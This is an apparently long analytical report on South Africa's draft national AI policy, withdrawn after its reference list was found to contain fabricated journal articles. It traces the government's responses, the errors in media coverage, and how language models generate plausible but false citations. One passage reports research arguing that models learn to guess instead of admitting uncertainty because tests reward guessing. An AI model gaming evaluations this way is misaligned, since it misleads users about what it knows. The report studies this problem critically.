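In its reply to News24, the department referred to "minor referencing discrepancies" and asked for time to establish where they came from, but it was certain that these "technical referencing matters" did not affect "the substance, integrity or policy direction" of the draft. It added that work had begun in 2024 and that the document had since gone through many versions, with research, expert input and contributions from industry.

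"Discrepancy" fairly describes the misspelt name in the Russell and Norvig entry, but not an article that nobody wrote. The reply's logic also had a gap, because if the department did not know how the false entries had got into the list, it could not know whether the main text had the same problem. The department could have made a better defence by pointing out that none of the draft's footnotes cites any of the suspect entries, but nothing in the quoted reply suggests that anyone had checked this.

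Malatsi took the matter more seriously. He announced on X that Saturday that the director-general would investigate and act against anyone at fault, TechCentral reported. He did not yet withdraw the draft.

### Political pressure over the weekend

Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), which joined its old rival, the African National Congress (ANC), in a coalition government in 2024. The DA had promised to govern better and more accountably than the ANC had, so a careless policy document from one of its most senior figures was especially embarrassing.

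Khusela Diko, the ANC MP who chairs the portfolio committee, demanded on X that Malatsi scrap the document. She wanted it properly reviewed, this time without ChatGPT, and released for public comment again only once he could fully stand behind it. She also accused him of looking for "a scapegoat (or should we say a scape-bot?)". Nobody had yet shown that the department had used ChatGPT, but its director-general later confirmed that officials had edited the text with it.

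Dean Macpherson, the DA's Minister of Public Works and Infrastructure, called Diko's intervention "the very definition of grandstanding". Diko answered that DA ministers were populists who would find governing harder than they had assumed. The exchange was mostly about the two parties, and Macpherson's quoted reply did not address whether the draft should be withdrawn. Malatsi withdrew it on Sunday evening, as Diko had asked.

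Phumzile van Damme made a similar demand on Saturday. She was the DA's shadow minister of communications for more than five years before she left the party on bad terms in 2021, and she now advises on disinformation internationally. Van Damme rejected any attempt to blame a junior official and argued that the department and the ministry had both failed to check the document. She saw the affair as another sign that the government did not understand technology. She warned that it could become a global story, like the consulting firm Deloitte's refund to the Australian government over a report with fabricated citations.

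Two days after the withdrawal, the ANC's MPs on the committee described it as "forced". That is plausible, since the demands came before Malatsi's announcement, but the department also confirmed the false references that same weekend, and either could have been enough to prompt the withdrawal. In the ANC's *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the MPs called on Malatsi to appear before the committee and identify the officials responsible for drafting and quality assurance. They did not mention that President Cyril Ramaphosa and the ANC's own ministers had also approved the draft, as MyBroadband pointed out. Before the scandal, the MPs had been planning their own public consultations so they could submit comments by 10 June.

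### The statement of 26 April

Malatsi announced the withdrawal on X, and SAnews published its report at 20:01 that evening. The full statement, reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, is less than 200 words long.

Malatsi's only finding about the references in the statement was that the list contained "various fictitious sources", which the department's internal questions had "now confirmed". He gave no number and named no entries, so the statement does not help settle whether entry 19 is false. He did not mention the footnotes.

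Malatsi then wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility". The department had told News24 the opposite, that the errors were technical and did not affect the draft's integrity. Malatsi did not acknowledge the change, but he criticised the department for falling short of the standard expected of the institution that leads South Africa's digital policy.

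He was more careful about the cause. He wrote that the "most plausible explanation" was that the draft included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". The lack of verification is practically certain, because anyone who looked for these articles would not have found them, but the use of AI was still an inference. Two days later, the ANC's MPs presented it as established, writing that internal investigations had confirmed the insertion of AI-generated citations.

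Malatsi also wrote that the lapse showed the need for "vigilant human oversight" of AI. DLA Piper attributed that phrase to the draft policy but probably got it from Malatsi.

The only specific promise in the statement was "consequence management", the South African public service's term for disciplining those responsible for a failure. Malatsi applied it to the people responsible "for drafting and quality assurance". That would cover officials, but not clearly Malatsi himself, who as minister had signed the notice inviting comments. He later apologised and told the public broadcaster SABC News that the affair was "a massive embarrassment to the department and the government".

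Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* noted that Malatsi gave no date for a new draft and did not say whether consultation would start again. He did not answer News24's question about whether AI had written any of the main text, or explain what would happen to comments already sent. He also did not mention Cabinet, which had approved the draft's publication, or the notice in the Government Gazette, which still invited comments.

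### Whether correcting the list would have been enough

Malatsi told Parliament on 12 May that withdrawal had been the only viable option, TechCentral reported. The law firm Adams & Adams agreed in *Rebuilding Trust in AI Policymaking*, calling the withdrawal "the only defensible decision" because the false references were a substantive failure that made the policy itself unreliable. Another law firm, ENS, argued more generally in *Withdrawal Of South Africa's Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that regulation needs accurate evidence to be legitimate and effective.

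The department's first reply implied that it could correct the reference list and keep the policy's text. The Department of Home Affairs took the same position days later, when News24 found more than 100 fake references in its revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. It argued that the references were in a standalone list and did not materially affect its proposals.

Two outside experts also defended the draft policy's content, although neither argued that the withdrawal was wrong. Dirk Brand, a legal consultant who lectures part-time at Stellenbosch University, described the draft as "quite balanced" and "quite useful" in Currency's *SA's AI policy needs a reboot — not a funeral, say analysts* (2026). He called the error unacceptable but wanted the department to publish a corrected version as soon as possible.

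Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, which ranks countries on responsible AI, made the fullest case for keeping the text. In *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, she argued that the scandal had damaged the policy's credibility, which depends on accurate evidence, but not necessarily its legitimacy, which comes from the government's mandate and the process behind the document. Adams praised the draft for tying AI to constitutional rights, dealing with inequality and offering remedies to people harmed by AI. She had taken part in the consultations for years, so she knew the process well but was also defending work that she and her colleagues had contributed to.

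Her distinction between evidence and process is useful but too neat. Under the 2024 Framework, officials must critically evaluate their evidence before a policy goes to Cabinet. If they cited articles that did not exist, they failed at part of the process, even though the consultations were real.

Adams also warned against delay, arguing that without a policy the state would be in a weaker position in its negotiations with companies such as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. This is a reason to work quickly, but it is less relevant to the withdrawal itself. A draft out for comment could have guided the government's negotiators without binding either side, and the negotiators could still read it after 26 April.

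None of the footnotes cites any of the seven suspect entries, so deleting those entries would have left the main text unchanged. This supports the department's claim that the errors did not affect the policy's direction. It also weakens Adams & Adams' statement that the draft relied in part on sources that do not exist, since the only possible sign of such reliance in the document is the apparently false source in footnote 23.

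The news site Daily Maverick went much further, reporting that the problem affected three of the six pillars, or over a third of the policy, and that the drafters had justified their categories of high-risk AI by citing "Müller Schmidt 2024" in the *European Journal of Law and Technology*. In the published draft, however, the risk rules have no sources, and all seven suspect entries are about South Africa or Africa and date from 2021 to 2023. Neither News24 nor Article One named a reference by Müller Schmidt among its examples.

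But the footnotes don't fully support the department either. The fabricated articles have no visible effect on the proposals because the drafters cited no sources for any of them. They had described their process as "evidence-based", and readers could check this only against the reference list. Without the false entries, that list has at most one journal article about AI in South Africa or elsewhere in Africa. Deleting the false entries would have made the list accurate, but the department would still have had to show what evidence it had used.

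Instead of withdrawing the draft, the department could have paused the consultation, published a corrected reference list, disclosed any use of AI and then given people more time to comment. McCrindle had already asked for an extension. This might have saved months, since the department later set January 2027 as its target for publishing a new draft for comment.

Withdrawal was therefore reasonable, but not the only defensible choice. The best argument for it is that on 26 April the department could not vouch for the rest of the document. It did not know who or what had produced the false references, and it had not said whether AI had written any of the text. Asking the public to spend six more weeks commenting on such a document would have been hard to justify. The department needed to stop the consultation immediately, but its uncertainty about the draft did not mean that the proposals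 were wrong.

The department's later plans also suggest that it thought some of the draft was worth keeping. On 26 May Malatsi told the portfolio committee that "a reasonable size of the substance" had not been widely contested before the scandal, Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*. The department asked its new advisory panel to assess the existing policy positions and to recommend real sources to replace the fictitious ones. If the panel only looks for articles that support those positions, the new references will be accurate, but the department will still have chosen its positions before finding the evidence.

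### Critics who objected to the draft anyway

Malatsi said that much of the draft had not been widely contested, but the public had had only two weeks to read it, and some of the early criticism was severe. Stafford Masie attacked the basic order of the department's plans in an open letter that TechCentral published on 16 April, ten days before the withdrawal. He argued that South Africa first needed affordable computing power, electricity and investment, and that without them the seven new bodies would have little to govern. He wanted to replace all seven with a single National AI Office.

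Masie especially criticised the draft for covering energy in only one bullet point. By his figures, South Africa's peak demand in March was about 26.5 gigawatts, while available capacity regularly exceeded 28. He thought the country could use this surplus to attract data centres that could not get enough power in the United States. He also objected that the draft had no measurable targets and mentioned tax breaks and an innovation fund without specifying how either would work. He praised some of it, including the plans for local data and indigenous languages. None of these points depends on the reference list, which nobody had publicly questioned when Masie made them.

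Others welcomed the withdrawal partly because they disliked the policy. Ayanda Zulu of the Free Market Foundation, which favours less regulation, argued in *Why the Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft AI Policy is Justified* (2026) that the department was importing a version of the European Union's AI Act. Zulu expected such rules to fall behind the technology and to favour large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than start-ups. African Liberty's *South Africa's Restrictive AI Policy Entrenches Stagnation* asked why the country needed an AI policy at all.

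Alexandre Essomme, co-chair of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Sustainable Development, also supported the withdrawal but wanted more rules in several areas. His paper, *A Development-First Critique of South Africa's Withdrawn AI Policy*, listed ten gaps in the draft. He called for mandatory impact assessments before public bodies use AI, a system for reporting AI incidents and a separate chapter on generative AI. He also wanted a legal right to challenge automated decisions, where the draft had proposed only a route through an ombudsperson.

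Essomme added that the centre's own review had already "flagged irregularities" in parts of the references. He did not say when, or whether the centre had told the department, so his claim does not change the known order of discovery.

DLA Piper's lawyers, who treated the withdrawal as an opportunity to improve the policy, thought the drafters had concentrated on governing AI and offered too little to the companies building it. They also found that the draft left basic questions unanswered, such as who would pay for the AI Insurance Superfund and who counted as an "AI professional" under the proposed code of conduct. Brand also thought the draft perhaps proposed too many new institutions, and that the drafters should have looked more closely at the existing Information Regulator, which oversees data protection.

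These critics would not have agreed on a replacement. Zulu wanted to rely mostly on the market, Essomme wanted stronger obligations, and Masie wanted the state to invest first. A new draft gave each of them another chance to change the policy, so any support they gave for withdrawal is weak evidence that the false references had ruined it.

### Cabinet's approval and the Gazette notice

The formal steps came in June:

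| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Malatsi signs the withdrawal notice |
| 5 June | The government announces that Cabinet has approved the withdrawal |
| 10 June | The original deadline for comments passes |
| 12 June | The withdrawal notice appears in the Government Gazette |

Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced Cabinet's decision at a briefing in Pretoria. She said the withdrawal would allow a "rework" of the policy so that it achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI. In the remarks SAnews quoted, she did not mention the fabricated references. She also gave the draft's publication date as March, when Cabinet first considered it, instead of April.

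MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) said it was unclear why a two-paragraph notice had taken a month and a half. The most likely reason is that Malatsi waited for Cabinet. Cabinet had approved the draft's publication, so it made sense to get its approval for the withdrawal too. Malatsi signed the notice the day before the government announced that approval. This does not explain why Cabinet's decision came so late.

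Malatsi withdrew Notice 3880 of 10 April through Notice 3978 in Government Gazette 54840, the department's *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026). He gave no reason in the notice, under which the draft policy "is withdrawn in its entirety effective from the date of publication".

"In its entirety" means that the whole draft was withdrawn, not only its reference list. The effective date is less clear because the sentence does not specify which publication it means. The most natural reading is the publication of the withdrawal notice on 12 June. But the sentence also says that the draft "was published for public comments", so a reader could take the date to be 10 April, as if the draft had never been open for comment. A withdrawal backdated by two months would normally need clearer wording, so 12 June is the better reading. Neither reading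 gives 26 April, the date that the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert uses for the withdrawal.

### The draft's status between April and June

The minister responsible had publicly abandoned the draft, which was never binding, by 26 April, but the formal withdrawal took effect only on 12 June. Until then Notice 3880 remained in the Gazette, and its call for comments stayed formally open until the deadline of 10 June.

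Official channels could easily have confused people. The department's website still listed the draft under "popular topics" when Malatsi announced the withdrawal, according to the legal publisher Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The site had no media statement about the withdrawal when the publisher checked. Acts Online told readers to stop preparing submissions and disregard the June deadline. This was sensible advice, but it rested on Malatsi's announcement, since he had not yet changed the notice. In May, a month before the formal withdrawal, the same publisher described the draft as "formally withdrawn".

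The law firm Michalsons wrote more cautiously that Malatsi had withdrawn the policy "in a statement" and that everyone was now in "a holding pattern". Below that news, its web page still invited readers to comment on the draft.

Companies received conflicting advice about what to do in the meantime. On 25 May, ENS recommended that they consider how the draft would apply to them and begin taking steps to comply. In June, Acts Online's *Cabinet Approves Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026) recommended that they stop aligning with the draft and follow existing data protection law. Fasken pointed to the 2024 Framework, which was "still firmly in place", and expected it to shape the next draft as well.

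Fasken was right that the withdrawal did not affect the 2024 Framework, since Malatsi's June notice covers only Notice 3880. But the framework, like the draft, created no duties for companies. Their obligations came from laws such as the Protection of Personal Information Act, which applied to AI systems both before the draft appeared and after its withdrawal. A company that followed ENS's advice could still benefit from assigning responsibility for its AI systems or keeping better records, but it would have been preparing for rules that the department might never propose again.

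## How Reuters and other outlets reported it

Reuters reported the withdrawal on Monday 27 April, the day after Malatsi announced it. Outlets from Malaysia to Nigeria reprinted or rewrote the report, which was accurate but short and left out who had found the false references and how many there were. Some later writers gave those details incorrectly, and others made mistakes unrelated to the Reuters report.

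### What Reuters reported

The Malaysian newspaper The Star carried the full text of Peyton's report, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. It is just under 200 words long, about 60 of them quoted from Malatsi's statement on X. Peyton wrote that South Africa had withdrawn its first draft AI policy after "revelations" that the reference list contained fictitious sources which "appeared to have been AI-generated". The quotations cover the likely cause, the damage to the draft's credibility and the need for human oversight. The report also gives background on the draft, including three of the seven proposed bodies and the planned tax breaks, grants and subsidies. It says Malatsi had promised consequences but had not said when a new draft would appear.

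A reporter could have written all of this from the minister's statement and the draft policy. Peyton did not mention News24 or Article One, give the number of false entries or describe any of them. These details are not in Malatsi's statement either. The main point still holds because the responsible minister had publicly confirmed it, but readers could not tell whether the list had a few false entries or dozens.

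Peyton also narrowed Malatsi's promise slightly. Malatsi had announced discipline for those responsible "for drafting and quality assurance", according to the text reproduced by Fasken, but Peyton mentioned only the drafting, which left out the people who should have caught the errors. The headline was also more definite than the article because it called the sources "AI-generated" without the word "appeared".

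### Reprints and rewrites

The South African site Polity published the Reuters report word for word on 28 April as *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Daily Investor's *Minister withdraws AI policy that used fake sources* had the same opening paragraphs under a new headline. Some South Africans therefore read the story in an agency report that did not name the South African newsroom that had discovered the fake sources. Abroad, TRT Afrika's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* kept the headline and wording, and the radio station 97.9 WEVE ran the text on its website with Peyton's byline.

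Other outlets rewrote the Reuters report. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay quoted Malatsi "according to Reuters", although he had posted the words publicly. Arise News' *South Africa Pulls AI Policy Draft After Fake References Found In Document* paraphrased the opening and kept the caution about whether AI had generated the sources. Inshorts' three-sentence digest, *S Africa withdraws AI policy draft over fake AI-created citations*, dropped that caution and called them "AI-generated".

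### How the main reports compare

Several outlets produced fuller or more independent accounts. Schutters (2026) reported the news in Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* and explained how the fabrications had supposedly come about. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) was a short item for its Africa newsletter. African Business' *South Africa’s AI policy withdrawn after AI-generated citations found* quoted much of the minister's statement, and The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* was a long commentary. The table lists them alongside Reuters, News24 and TechCentral.

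| Report | Who found the false references | How many | Did AI invent them? | What AI produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News24 | News24 | At least six | "Most likely" | References; main text left open |
| TechCentral | News24 | At least six | "Almost certainly" | References; perhaps the policy too |
| Schutters (Daily Maverick) | News24 | No number | Yes | References and at least one section of the policy |
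| Peyton (Reuters) | Not named | No number | "Appeared" to | References |
| Semafor | South Africa itself | "Several" | "Apparently" | References |
| African Business | Not named | No number | "Most likely" | References |
| The Next Web | News24 | At least six | Yes | The whole policy, in the headline |

Daily Maverick and The Next Web credited News24 but made the strongest claims about AI, which News24 had not made. Reuters, Semafor and African Business did not name News24, but their articles were closer to News24's cautious approach. All three still put "AI-generated" in their headlines.

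TechCentral was the most informative of the six outlets that followed News24. It gave the source, the minimum number of fabricated references and the length of the reference list, and distinguished missing journals from missing articles. It was tentative about the main text, writing in its report on the withdrawal that the policy "may have been compiled using AI tools".

Unlike Reuters, African Business included a longer passage from Malatsi's interview with the public broadcaster SABC. In the interview, he accepted responsibility for a "lack of robust oversight" and promised closer editorial checks before the next draft went out for comment.

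### How six false entries became six of 67 "research papers"

News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were made up, and that the 67 included submissions to the government as well as articles.

TechCentral distinguished the number of fabricated references from the total, reporting "at least six academic citations" in a "67-reference list". WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* also made this distinction, referring to a "67-item reference list".

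The Next Web merged them into "at least 6 of its 67 academic citations", so that "academic" now described the whole list. On 6 May, Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026) changed the phrase again, to "six of the 67 cited research papers". It attributed the count to Malatsi, but his withdrawal statement gave no number.

The first ten entries that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published are enough to disprove the later versions. Three are submissions, from the Academy of Science, an association of investment companies and the banking association. Entries 2 and 3 are a working paper and an introduction to AI from a university repository. Entry 7 is a newspaper article, and entry 8 is from the *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine. Only entries 5, 9 and 10 are journal articles, and all three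 are among News24's examples of fabrication.

The error understates the problem, because the six false entries are 9% of the whole list but 35% of its journal and proceedings articles.

Readers could also wrongly conclude that all 67 references were false. The list includes genuine research, such as Rudin's article on machine-learning models, as well as the submissions. The Next Web's headline includes the sentence "The citations were fake" without a number, although its article gives one. The outlet also attributed to Malatsi the view that the drafters had not verified "a single reference", when he had written only that there was no "proper verification".

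### Real and invented journals

The Next Web wrote, "The journals were real", and GMX, an email provider with a news site, repeated the point. ITWeb's *Malatsi withdraws SA’s draft national AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) instead reported that several of the academic journals "are completely fictitious" and attributed the phrase to News24. But News24 had used those words about journal articles, and by dropping "articles", ITWeb changed the claim to one about the journals themselves. ITWeb repeated the error seven weeks later in *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

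Only one of the journals cited in the seven suspect entries, the *AI Policy Journal*, appears to be invented. The technology site Stuff, which republished an article from The Conversation, correctly described both kinds of fabrication, an invented journal and an invented article in a real one. However, it referred to more than one invented journal, when only one is known. It also called the draft an attempt at a "binding" framework, which the draft was not.

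TechCentral and The Next Web overstated what the journal editors had told News24. Both reported that editors of three journals had "independently confirmed" that the articles never appeared. Griffiths and Simpson confirmed this for their journals, but Gill of *AI & Society* said only that he could not locate the article.

TechCentral's second report added that, according to News24, several authors "credited with foundational research" had never written on these topics. News24 had not reported this. It had asked editors about their own journals and had not published any search of the authors' other work. The Next Web used the same unusual phrase, so it may have relied on TechCentral or on a source they shared. It also wrote that the references named "real people", which nobody had established.

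### Who found the problem and who reported it first

*South Africa withdraws AI policy*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, wrongly credits officials with finding the false sources and Reuters with reporting the story first.

News24 published two days before Reuters. An article about the draft's consultation and withdrawal on the South African Medical Association's journals site dates the News24 report 25 April and gives the same day as its access date. TechCentral, ITWeb and the government's news agency, SAnews, had reported the withdrawal by the evening of 26 April.

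McCrindle, a tipster and News24 found the false references, which the department at first called minor discrepancies. Semafor and Tech Newsday, like CADE, wrongly credited officials with the discovery. The mistake is understandable, because Reuters did not name the source of the "revelations" and SAnews had written that the withdrawal followed "an internal process". The withdrawal did follow such a process, but SAnews left out the reporting that had prompted it. Nozulela (2026) did credit "media reports" in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*, but did not name News24.

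News24's own headline was flawed. The medical association's article cites the report under the title "Govt used fake, made-up research for SA's AI policy", but nobody can use research that does not exist. The report also carried a more careful title, which refers to a draft that "cites fictitious references". ITWeb repeated the stronger version when it described made-up research "used to draft" the framework.

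### Whether AI wrote the policy

The most consequential error is The Next Web's headline, *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The article's only evidence for this is the references and Malatsi's explanation, which concerned just the citations. DLA Piper similarly told its clients that the false references "suggested" that AI tools had generated the draft.

News24 had left open whether AI wrote the policy. Two officials later admitted that they had edited the document with ChatGPT, which confirms some AI use but not that AI wrote the policy. The claim that it did persisted. In September, the introduction to an article by Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, included a joke about what happens when "someone uses AI to draft a new national AI policy".

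The earlier Daily Maverick article was more specific but less reliable. It referred to a language model "used to compile that policy section", meaning the section on responsible governance, and gave the example of "Müller Schmidt 2024", a reference that appears in neither the reference list nor the footnotes. It also listed "Economic Transformation" as one of the three affected pillars, but the draft has no pillar by that name. The phrase is one of the hopes for the future in the draft's Futures Triangle analysis, and the nearest pillar is "AI for Inclusive Growth and Job Creation". The Next Web also left out that pillar and reported five pillars instead of six.

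### Sixteen or seventeen days

Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, 16 days after the draft appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April. Stuff gave the same figure. The Next Web dated the announcement to 27 April, 17 days after publication. Its writer may have taken the date from the Reuters report, although Peyton correctly placed Malatsi's post on Sunday, the 26th. Counting both 10 and 26 April also gives 17 days. The formal withdrawal came on 12 June, 63 days after publication.

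### An invented expert and an extra fabricated reference

AcademicJobs, a recruitment site for universities, published two articles about the affair that also contain inventions. One of them, *The Discovery of Fictitious References in South Africa's Draft AI Policy*, attributes a comment on AI literacy to a researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand called "Dr. [fictional based on real]". The placeholder suggests that a person or a language model made up the quotation and that no one checked the page before publication.

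The same article misquotes Malatsi as calling the department an institution "entrusted with such a critical mandate". In the statement that Fasken reproduced, he wrote that it was "entrusted with the role to lead" the country's digital policy environment. The article also presents El Hadi's paper as fabricated, even though the draft gives a full link to it on an Egyptian journal platform.

The second AcademicJobs article dates the withdrawal differently from the first. Its example of a fabricated reference is "Ethical Implications of AI in Governance" by "J. Smith et al.", and it names the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as a source of such phantom articles. Neither the title nor the journal appears in the department's reference list published in the Gazette. The only Smiths in the list are M. Smith, listed with R. Mahomed in entry 56, and L. Smith, the second author of entry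 33.

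## How invented references could have entered the draft

Somebody added the fabricated references after August 2024. The reference list in the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (the 2024 Framework) has 12 entries, and none of the seven suspect journal references is among them. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies kept all 12 in the draft policy and added 55 more:

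| Kind of entry | 2024 Framework | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Works already in the 2024 Framework | 12 | 12 |
| Submissions on the 2024 Framework | 0 | 28 |
| Suspect journal references | 0 | 7 |
| Other new entries with titles in quotation marks | 0 | 4 |
| Other new entries | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 12 | 67 |

The longer list is alphabetical, so it doesn't show the order in which the drafters added the entries. Eleven entries have quotation marks, including the suspect references and a genuine article by the law firm Fairbridges dated 30 August 2024. Their shared formatting suggests that the drafters added them together, in which case they did so after that date and probably no later than March 2026, the month printed on the draft. The best guess is late 2024 or early 2025, because none of the eleven is dated later than 2024, while two other entries in the list are from 2025.

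The draft's list also corrects two of the 12 older entries, which each had a stray capital letter in the 2024 Framework ("Emerging Trends In South Africa", for instance). It keeps the misspelt names "Russel" and "Merimadi". So a person or an editing program corrected the formatting of at least some entries without checking them against the works themselves.

### How a language model produces a reference

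A language model writes by prediction. It calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reference made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product of these steps:

P(reference | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it. None of them measures whether the article exists.

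For a famous article, the most likely continuation is usually also the correct one. "Deep learning" by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, entry 37 in the draft's list, appears in thousands of other reference lists with the same journal, volume and pages.

Now suppose that an official asks a chatbot for South African research on AI and the law. Nobody has published such a request, but entry 9, by Burman and Sewpersadh, shows what could happen:

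1. The words "South African" in the request make surnames found in South Africa more likely.
2. The title repeats the subject of the request and adds a stock academic phrase, "Balancing Innovation and Accountability".
3. After "South African Journal of", the word "Philosophy" is a likely continuation because a journal of that name exists. This would explain how an article on legal frameworks ended up in a philosophy journal.
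4. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits an article of normal length.

Anné Verhoef, the philosophy professor News24 consulted, similarly said that these tools anticipate which sources would make a text look credible, and that their makers program them "to always provide an answer". The second claim is overstated, since models sometimes decline to answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declined to answer by default, but that a familiar name could switch this default off. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. It declined to name one by a less famous researcher. The risk of invented references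 is therefore high when a subject is familiar but the individual publications are not. AI ethics in South Africa fits that description, because a model's training text has plenty about AI ethics and about South Africa, but much less research on the two together.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason for this. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them from text that states them. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model will get at least about 20% of them wrong after its initial training. The page numbers of an obscure article are this kind of fact. Later training can reduce such errors, but the researchers argue that they persist because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't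 know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting uncertainty.

### How often models invent references, and what search changes

Linardon and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of thin coverage in an experiment published in *JMIR Mental Health*. They asked GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to write six literature reviews, one general and one specialised for each of three mental disorders. They then looked up all 176 references:

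| Subject of the reviews | References | Fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 | 29% |
| All | 176 | 35 | 20% |

Depression has by far the largest literature of the three. For binge eating disorder, 17% of the references in the general review were fabricated, compared with 46% in the specialised one. Of the 141 references to real works, 45% contained errors, most often a wrong DOI. The experiment tested only GPT-4o in one field, but that model was available in ChatGPT during much of the period when someone added the suspect entries.

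*GhostCite* (2026), a broader study, tested 13 models in 40 fields of research and found that between 14% and 95% of the references they gave were fabricated, depending on the model. The range is too wide to predict how an unknown model would have answered an unknown request from a South African official, but it does show that seven invented articles would have been an unremarkable result.

A chatbot that searches the web before answering can copy the details of a reference from a page it has found. This helps a great deal if the search finds the right page, but if it doesn't, the model can still fill the gaps by prediction. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) tested eight chatbots with search for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. They gave each one 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Overall, more than 60% of the answers were wrong,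 and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Finding a news article from an excerpt is a different task from listing research on a subject, so these rates do not carry over to academic references. But they are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's use of search as proof that a source is real.

A database lookup is more reliable because it can be a separate step that involves no prediction. A program searches a catalogue of published work for the title or DOI of each reference and flags any that have no match. The researcher Damien Charlotin built software to find hallucinated citations, and it flagged at least four in the draft policy, according to Techdirt's *South Africa Used AI To Write Its Now Withdrawn AI Policy*. A person still has to check the flagged references, because such a program can wrongly flag real papers from small journals that the catalogues cover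 badly, which could easily happen with the *African Journal of Public Affairs*.

### Whether a model invented these entries

The suspect entries look very much like the output of this process. They have generic titles, plausible surnames and ordinary page ranges. The volume numbers are better evidence, because in at least four of the six real journals the volume matches the year. For example, volume 41 of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* came out in 2022, and volume 67 of the *Journal of African Law* in 2023. A model can pick up such pairings from other references in its training text. Most people would have to look them up, and anyone who opened the journals' websites to check would have found real articles to cite.

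The opinions of the people involved add less. Dominic Griffiths, the editor who blamed AI for entry 9, was drawing an inference.

Malatsi became more certain over time. On 26 April he called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". Two days later, *Malatsi says there’ll be consequences for those responsible* (Goba, 2026) reported him as saying that an internal investigation had established that AI tools were used to draw up the draft. On 12 May he told MPs that generative AI "was used irresponsibly during the drafting", TechCentral reported. By 26 May he was describing a "massive oversight and non-disclosure around the use of AI", according to MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa’s botched AI policy announced* (2026).

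The department published no evidence to support this growing confidence. The main new fact it disclosed in those weeks was that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. This makes AI-generated references more likely, because the drafters had access to a tool that can invent them, but it does not show that ChatGPT produced these references.

A person could also have made the entries up, and an official under pressure to make the policy look well researched would have had a motive. But this is unlikely, because no statement in the draft depends on the seven articles, and copying real ones from Google Scholar would have been quicker and safer than inventing names, titles and page numbers. It is also unlikely that someone misremembered real articles. A search can usually still find the source when a reference contains mistakes, as with the misspelt reference to Russell and Norvig's textbook,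 but News24 searched for three of the titles and found nothing.

Language models have also produced this kind of error in many other places. Ndlovu (2026), in *The AI policy that AI broke*, grouped the draft policy with cases in American courts and Australian government reports. These cases, the volume numbers and the use of ChatGPT together make it very likely that a model invented the entries. It is much less clear who used the model and whether that person worked for the department.

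### ChatGPT and the document from Chile

Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, told the portfolio committee on 26 May that ChatGPT "was used for the editing of the policy document", in ITWeb's paraphrase. She also said the department had traced the fictitious references to a document from Chile.

Correcting a text's grammar does not require new sources, but a chatbot asked to strengthen the text or add supporting sources may well produce seven new journal articles. Jordan-Dyani did not say what kind of editing the officials had asked for. The surviving spelling mistakes suggest that they did not have ChatGPT rewrite the whole reference list, because it would probably have corrected a name as famous as Stuart Russell's.

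Jordan-Dyani said someone had shared the Chilean document with the officials, who translated it from Spanish into English and used it as context for the draft. Moonstone reported that she called it "the source at which the information emanates in terms of those references". But she was partly repeating what others had told her, since in the longer quotation in Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references* she introduced the document with "we're told, that it's from Chile". Khusela Diko, the committee's chair, asked whether fictitious references in the Chilean document had ended up in South Africa's national policy. Jordan-Dyani would not confirm this and said it was part of the investigation.

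All seven suspect references are about South Africa or Africa, which is a good reason to doubt that they came from a Chilean text. The genuine entries with the same formatting are even less likely to have come from one. They include South African lawyers' articles about the 2024 Framework, which few people in Chile would have had any reason to cite.

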